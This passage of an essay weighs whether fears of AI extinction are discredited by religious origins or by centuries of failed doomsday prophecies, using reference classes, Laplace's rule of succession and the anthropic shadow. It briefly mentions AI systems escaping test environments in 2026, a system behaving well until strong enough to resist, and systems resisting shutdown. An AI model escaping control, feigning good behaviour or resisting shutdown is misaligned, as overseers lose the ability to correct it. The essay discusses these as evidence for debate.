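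A bystander with no decision to make can stay calm without defending that view, because the burden of proof is on the person who predicts a catastrophe. But a company that trains a more powerful model is acting on the belief that doing so is safe enough, and that belief needs evidence as much as its opposite does. Katir's confidence that the gods steer the world away from disaster is also a forecast, and its origin is plainly religious.

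A Christian background can also make people complacent. In the fifth century, Augustine taught the Church to distrust anyone who announced that the end was near, so a Westerner who scoffs at AI warnings may be following a Christian habit. Billet's study found a similar complacency among Americans who expected God to bring about the end. A critic who traces the alarm to Christianity but overlooks the complacency is considering only the influence that supports their conclusion.

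Kahane has a similar complaint about Peter Singer, a philosopher who uses the origins of moral intuitions to discredit those he rejects. Kahane thinks such arguments, if they work at all, count against far more beliefs than the people who use them intend. Srinivasan adds that they may count against the critic's own principles, since philosophers' views about what makes a belief justified also depend on where they studied.

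Srinivasan doesn't conclude that everyone is equally ignorant. Someone who keeps a belief while admitting that another upbringing would have produced a different one must think they were lucky, and sometimes they were. William Paley, who died four years before Darwin was born, believed that God had designed every living thing. We know better because we live later, and Paley would probably have agreed with us if he had seen Darwin's evidence. A Christian can't expect to win over a Hindu just by producing more evidence. Most of the dispute about AI is like Paley's case. Zhao and Omohundro disagree about whether a machine has to be self-aware to be dangerous, and the behavior of more capable machines will provide evidence on that question, regardless of what either man read as a child.

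### Who decides which risks matter

The best reply to all this is that many critics object to a small, unrepresentative group deciding which dangers the world should worry about, and never meant to show that the fear is false. *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims* reports Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp's objection that utilitarianism, the theory that we should aim for the greatest total wellbeing, dominates the study of existential risk although most people don't hold it. Audra Mitchell and Aadita Chaudhury are concerned about the influence of people from dominant social groups. Ali's objection to the photograph of six white Europeans saving the world is similar.

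Srinivasan gives this reply a philosophical basis. She argues that Nietzsche and Foucault, the best-known writers of critical genealogies, cared less about whether a belief was true than about what it did, such as whose power it protected. Her modern example is the historian Samuel Moyn, who argues that talk of human rights has helped powerful states justify their interventions and has done little about inequality. People can accept that and still believe in human rights. Similarly, a critic can be right that talk of extinction brings money and attention to the companies that build AI, even if the danger is real. Queloz, in *Genealogy, Evaluation, and Engineering*, points out that such histories can also support an idea, when they trace it to an important practical need. Wiener's worry about machines too fast to interrupt may be one such idea, since he was thinking about factories and nuclear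 war.

The case for wider participation is strong on questions about values. Engineers don't know better than other people how much risk is acceptable, or in exchange for what. Compton settled on three in a million without asking anybody outside the bomb project. Krishnan's point that the acceptable risk from nuclear tests is an ethical question applies equally to AI. More varied participants would also make expert opinion better evidence, because people who formed their views separately are less likely to share a mistake.

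Wider participation would do less to settle how likely extinction is. *Why They Disagree* compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk from the podcast and judged that the two arguments contradicted each other in 82 per cent of the pairs. The speakers differed mainly about causes and forecasts. Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now. They disagree about how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. Values and definitions mattered much more in the podcast's arguments about AI companions. A more representative group would judge the value questions better, but it would have the same technical evidence about extinction as everybody else.

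The new participants would not necessarily care less about extinction. Zhao and Sujato already worry about it, and so do most of the Americans in the Quinnipiac poll. Critics who want a wider discussion because they expect it to move on to other subjects may be disappointed. The case for giving more people a say is strongest if the warnings are right, because then a few companies are risking the lives of people who have never had a chance to refuse.

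## What past failed doomsday predictions show

Someone can reject fears of AI extinction, whatever their origin, because people have predicted the end of the world for two thousand years and have always been wrong. This argument avoids the genetic fallacy because it rests on how similar predictions turned out. Thelot cites a Wikipedia list of more than 200 dated predictions, most of them Jewish, Christian or Muslim, and concludes from their resemblance to AI warnings that policymakers should give those warnings less weight. In *The AI messiah*, Ryan Briggs (2022) compares the expectation that superintelligence will arrive to religious claims that the world is about to be transformed, and thinks it is equally likely to be wrong.

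### A century of technological doomsdays

Ben Landau-Taylor, who studies society and industry, makes a secular version of the argument in *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, 2026). He finds no popular fear of technological doom during the Industrial Revolution. When Benjamin Franklin saw early balloons, he realised they would change warfare and hoped they would convince rulers that war was foolish. In the 1860s intellectuals worried that coal would run out, but the public took little notice. After the First World War, writers and politicians across the West suddenly began to warn that new weapons would destroy civilisation. In 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, told Parliament that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, mainly from the air.

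Since 1945, the expected cause of doomsday has shifted from nuclear fallout to overpopulation, exhausted resources, pollution, nuclear winter, global warming and now AI. In Landau-Taylor's account, each fear follows a similar course. Researchers describe something that would destroy civilisation if it went far enough, and their reasoning is usually sound. Some then sketch how it could happen within a decade or two, using looser assumptions that they state openly. Activists, journalists and film-makers repeat the sketch without the assumptions. After twenty or thirty years most people lose interest, although nobody has refuted the original reasoning.

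He thinks the mistake is to conclude that hostile machines will arrive soon because they are possible. People had imagined such machines since *R.U.R.*, and Yudkowsky and his allies added the claim that they are close.

Landau-Taylor doesn't trace fears of technological doom to Christianity. He points out that Christian millenarians expected Christ to transform the world into a permanent utopia, whereas modern prophets of doom expect technology to destroy it, though both beliefs affect people in similar ways. His dates also fit poorly with the claim that the modern fear descends from the Christian one. If Christian belief were enough to produce a popular fear of technological doom, that fear should have spread in the nineteenth century, when machines were already changing a more devout Europe, but it spread after 1918, when new weapons had just killed millions.

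He also accepts that technology is becoming more destructive, and writes, "Surely we are closer today than in 1918." The failed predictions on his list therefore come from periods when people had less power to destroy themselves. He recommends judging each prediction on its technical merits, and he does not think the technology of 2026 is especially close to ending civilisation.

Matthews (2026) argues in *The AI people have been right a lot* that sceptics in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, were too quick to dismiss dramatic forecasts about AI, because progress has repeatedly been faster than expected. The solution to the Navier–Stokes problem is a recent example. This makes it easier to believe that very capable AI will arrive soon, but it is not evidence that such AI would kill anyone.

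### One chance in 202

Laplace, who warned about comets, also worked out how to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. If we know nothing about how often a certain kind of prediction comes true, we can treat every success rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely. Then, if *s* out of *n* predictions have come true, the chance that the next one will is (*s* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2). This formula, called the rule of succession, amounts to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. If none of 200 predictions has come true, the chance that the next one will is 1 in 202, or about 0.5 per cent.

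This is probably too generous to prophets. By the same rule, the chance that at least one of the next 200 prophecies will come true is 200 in 401, or almost half, and few people who had read the list would bet on it at those odds. The rule ignores everything we know about how prophets choose their dates. Laplace recognized this limitation when he used five thousand years of sunrises to put the odds of another at about 1.8 million to one. He added that anyone who understood why the Sun rises should be far more confident.

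Yet even a 1 in 202 chance would be too high to justify ignoring a warning that everyone may die. It is about 1,650 times the three-in-a-million risk that Compton reportedly treated as the limit for the atomic bomb. Multiplying the chance by the world's population, as Kent did for the particle collider, gives an average of 41 million deaths among 8.3 billion people.

### Which predictions to count

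The answer also depends on which past predictions we count (the reference class). Landau-Taylor's essay describes about seven technological fears that won a wide public before AI. Civilisation survived in every case, though the Second World War partly fulfilled the predictions of the 1930s, since air forces burned whole cities. He estimates that the war killed about 7 per cent of Europeans, roughly the same share as the Thirty Years' War.

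Warnings by specialists about their own field have a more mixed record. In 1997 the Japanese seismologist Ishibashi Katsuhiko warned that an earthquake could cause a disaster at a nuclear power station, as happened at Fukushima in 2011. In 1976 American health officials prepared for a swine flu pandemic that never came. The last row of the table uses invented figures to show what a mixed record would imply.

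| Reference class | Predictions | Came true | Chance for the next one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dated prophecies of the end | 200 | 0 | 1 in 202 (0.5%) |
| Popular fears of technological doom | 7 | 0 | 1 in 9 (11%) |
| The same, counting the Second World War | 7 | 1 | 2 in 9 (22%) |
| Specialists' warnings of serious harm (invented figures) | 20 | 8 | 9 in 22 (41%) |

The chance is higher for technological fears than for prophecies because seven failures are weaker evidence than two hundred. The 41 per cent would be the chance of serious harm, such as a reactor accident or an epidemic, rather than of human extinction, which no specialist has ever correctly predicted.

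Warnings about AI fit several of these classes, and critics and supporters each tend to choose the one that suits them. Jones (2022) recalls in *The Hazards of Studying Secular Apocalyptic Thought* that more than fifty years ago the political theorist Judith Shklar and Blumenberg, the critic of the secularization thesis, complained that the category "secular apocalyptic thought" was vague and that people too often used it as a rhetorical weapon. Someone who lists Yudkowsky beside Lee Jang-rim, the Korean preacher who predicted the Rapture for October 1992, has decided how to regard his argument before examining its premises.

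A reference class can still provide a starting estimate, which should then change with the evidence. Suppose the technical evidence is 20 times more probable if the danger is real than if it isn't. Someone who started with a probability of 1 in 202 should raise it to about 9 per cent, and someone who started with 1 in 9 should raise it to about 71 per cent. Two people could therefore agree about every experiment and still disagree widely about the risk because their starting estimates differed.

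### Forecasts that nobody could record

If a forecast of human extinction had come true, nobody would be left to record it. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue that people who estimate risks from past frequencies therefore underestimate disasters that would leave no observers. The essay *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* applies this to prophecy. Anyone alive to check a preacher's past prediction of doomsday will find that it was wrong, so "for all we know, doomsday preachers may be great at their job."

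Supervolcanoes illustrate how the effect is supposed to work. Suppose that each period has a 50 per cent chance of an eruption, and that humanity survives only one eruption in ten. Out of 100 periods, 50 pass quietly, 5 bring an eruption that people survive, and 45 bring extinction. Survivors can look back only on the 55 periods without extinction, 5 of which had eruptions. They therefore observe a rate of 1 in 11, while the true rate is 1 in 2, or 5.5 times as high.

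The philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts this arithmetic but denies that survivors should multiply their estimate by 5.5. Survivors also know that they have survived for a long time, which would be very unlikely at the higher rate. The chance of surviving 20 periods is about 1 in 156,000 if the chance of an eruption is 50 per cent, and 18 per cent if it is 1 in 11. Thomas shows that the two effects cancel, so the observed frequency is a fair guide.

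Thomas supports this with an imaginary Martian who studies the Earth from a safe distance. Unlike us, she could have watched humanity die out. But she knows the same facts about past eruptions as we do, so Thomas thinks we should reach the same estimate. This seems right, though it depends on a disputed question about what people can infer from their own existence. If he is right, failed prophecies of extinction count against later ones, as failed predictions normally do.

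The anthropic shadow could hide only a catastrophe that left no observers. Most of the prophecies on Thelot's list, whether of a messiah, a war or the Rapture, would have left many witnesses if they had come true, so we can count their failures without worrying about missing observers.

Near misses are evidence too. In September 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a satellite warning of American missiles was a false alarm. Estimates of the risk of nuclear war based only on its absence since 1945 leave out such episodes. The AI systems that broke out of their testing environments in the summer of 2026 provide similar evidence. If models often escaped and did a little damage, and people always regained control, that would be some reason to expect recovery from larger failures. It would be a weaker reason if Bostrom is right that a system may behave well until it is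 strong enough to resist.

People also make the opposite mistake of underestimating dangers they have never experienced. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, cites research showing that people living on flood plains tended to treat recent floods as the worst that could happen, and that many refused flood insurance even when the government heavily subsidised it.

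### Warnings that people acted on

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would rise into the stratosphere and release chlorine. The chlorine would destroy ozone, which protects life on Earth from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing each spring. Two years later governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol, which cut production of the gases, and the ozone layer is now slowly recovering. In 2009 a NASA-led team calculated that without the treaty about two-thirds of the world's ozone would have been destroyed by 2065.

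Landau-Taylor cites the replacement of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as an example of industry solving its pollution problems, but industry replaced them because scientists warned about them and governments acted. It would be wrong to list the warning as a failed prediction, because Molina and Rowland described what would happen if people kept releasing CFCs, and people stopped. Antarctic measurements had already confirmed that CFCs destroy ozone, so it is fairest to count the mechanism as a success and the worst outcome as untested.

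In *The Population Bomb* (1968), Paul Ehrlich wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now". Because he said that nothing could prevent the famines, his defenders can't argue that his warning did, so the prediction counts as a failure.

When a predicted disaster doesn't happen, the forecaster can say the warning prevented it. That claim is more believable if people took the specific action the forecaster called for and the danger appeared where they didn't. The warning about ozone loss meets both conditions, because governments banned the gases responsible and the losses continued until they did.

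Yudkowsky and Soares's warning is conditional, like the ozone warning. Nobody has yet built a superintelligence, so humanity's survival so far is not evidence against the warning. Nobody can confirm it by waiting for the outcome either, so the evidence has to come from weaker AI systems.

### What to check in an AI forecast

*Millennial tendencies in responses to apocalyptic threats*, by the sociologist James Hughes (2008), examines the habits of thought that lead people to misjudge catastrophes. Hughes, then a director of the World Transhumanist Association, finds millenarian expectations in Europe, India and China, and in secular movements such as revolutionary socialism and fascism. These habits can make people underestimate or exaggerate a danger. *James Hughes on Apocalypticism and Millennialism* (Cannon, 2008) lists four errors that Hughes says to avoid: utopian optimism, apocalyptic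 pessimism, fatalist passivity and exclusive messianism, the belief that only one's own group can save the world. A reader can look for signs of these errors without technical training.

How forecasters revise their dates can help show whether they are responding to evidence. After critics took the 2025 scenario *AI 2027* to predict an apocalypse in 2027, its writers added a note explaining that they had considered 2027 the single most likely year for AI that matches people at most tasks, but that their median estimates ranged from 2028 to 2032. These estimates are consistent, because a year can be the most likely one even if the event will probably happen later. Revising a date is a bad sign only when the forecaster does it to save the prediction, as readers of the Daoist *Scripture of Divine Incantations* could by postponing its flood by sixty years. Forecasters who respond to evidence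 should sometimes move their dates closer and sometimes further away, just as astronomers both raised and lowered the odds of an asteroid impact.

A forecaster who says that doom is certain leaves people no reason to act, which leads to the fatalist passivity Hughes describes. But Landau-Taylor points out that careful writers who speak only of possible scenarios are never publicly proved wrong. Forecasters can avoid both problems by giving a probability and a date, and preferably also predicting something that will happen sooner. Coxon's warning included a date, the end of 2030, but no probability, so humanity's survival into 2031 would not refute it.

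Another useful check is whether a prediction comes with a promise of utopia, and who is supposed to deliver it. Hughes (2012) reports in *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-millennial Imagination, 1626–2030* that most believers in the singularity expected to be among the lucky people who would merge with superintelligence. A promised paradise can make almost any risk seem worth taking, so this check applies most of all to companies building the technology. A company casts itself as the saviour when it says it must build a dangerous system because its rivals would be less careful, though it may be right about those rivals.

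The most useful way to check a forecast is to ask what would change the forecaster's mind. Followers of the American preacher William Miller expected Christ to return on 22 October 1844. When he did not, some of them decided that he had begun a new stage of his work in heaven, a claim nobody could test. A pessimist about AI should be able to name an experimental result that would lower their estimate of the risk, such as very capable systems that still accept shutdown when they have a strong reason to resist it. An optimist should likewise be able to say what kind of failure would persuade them to stop building AI.
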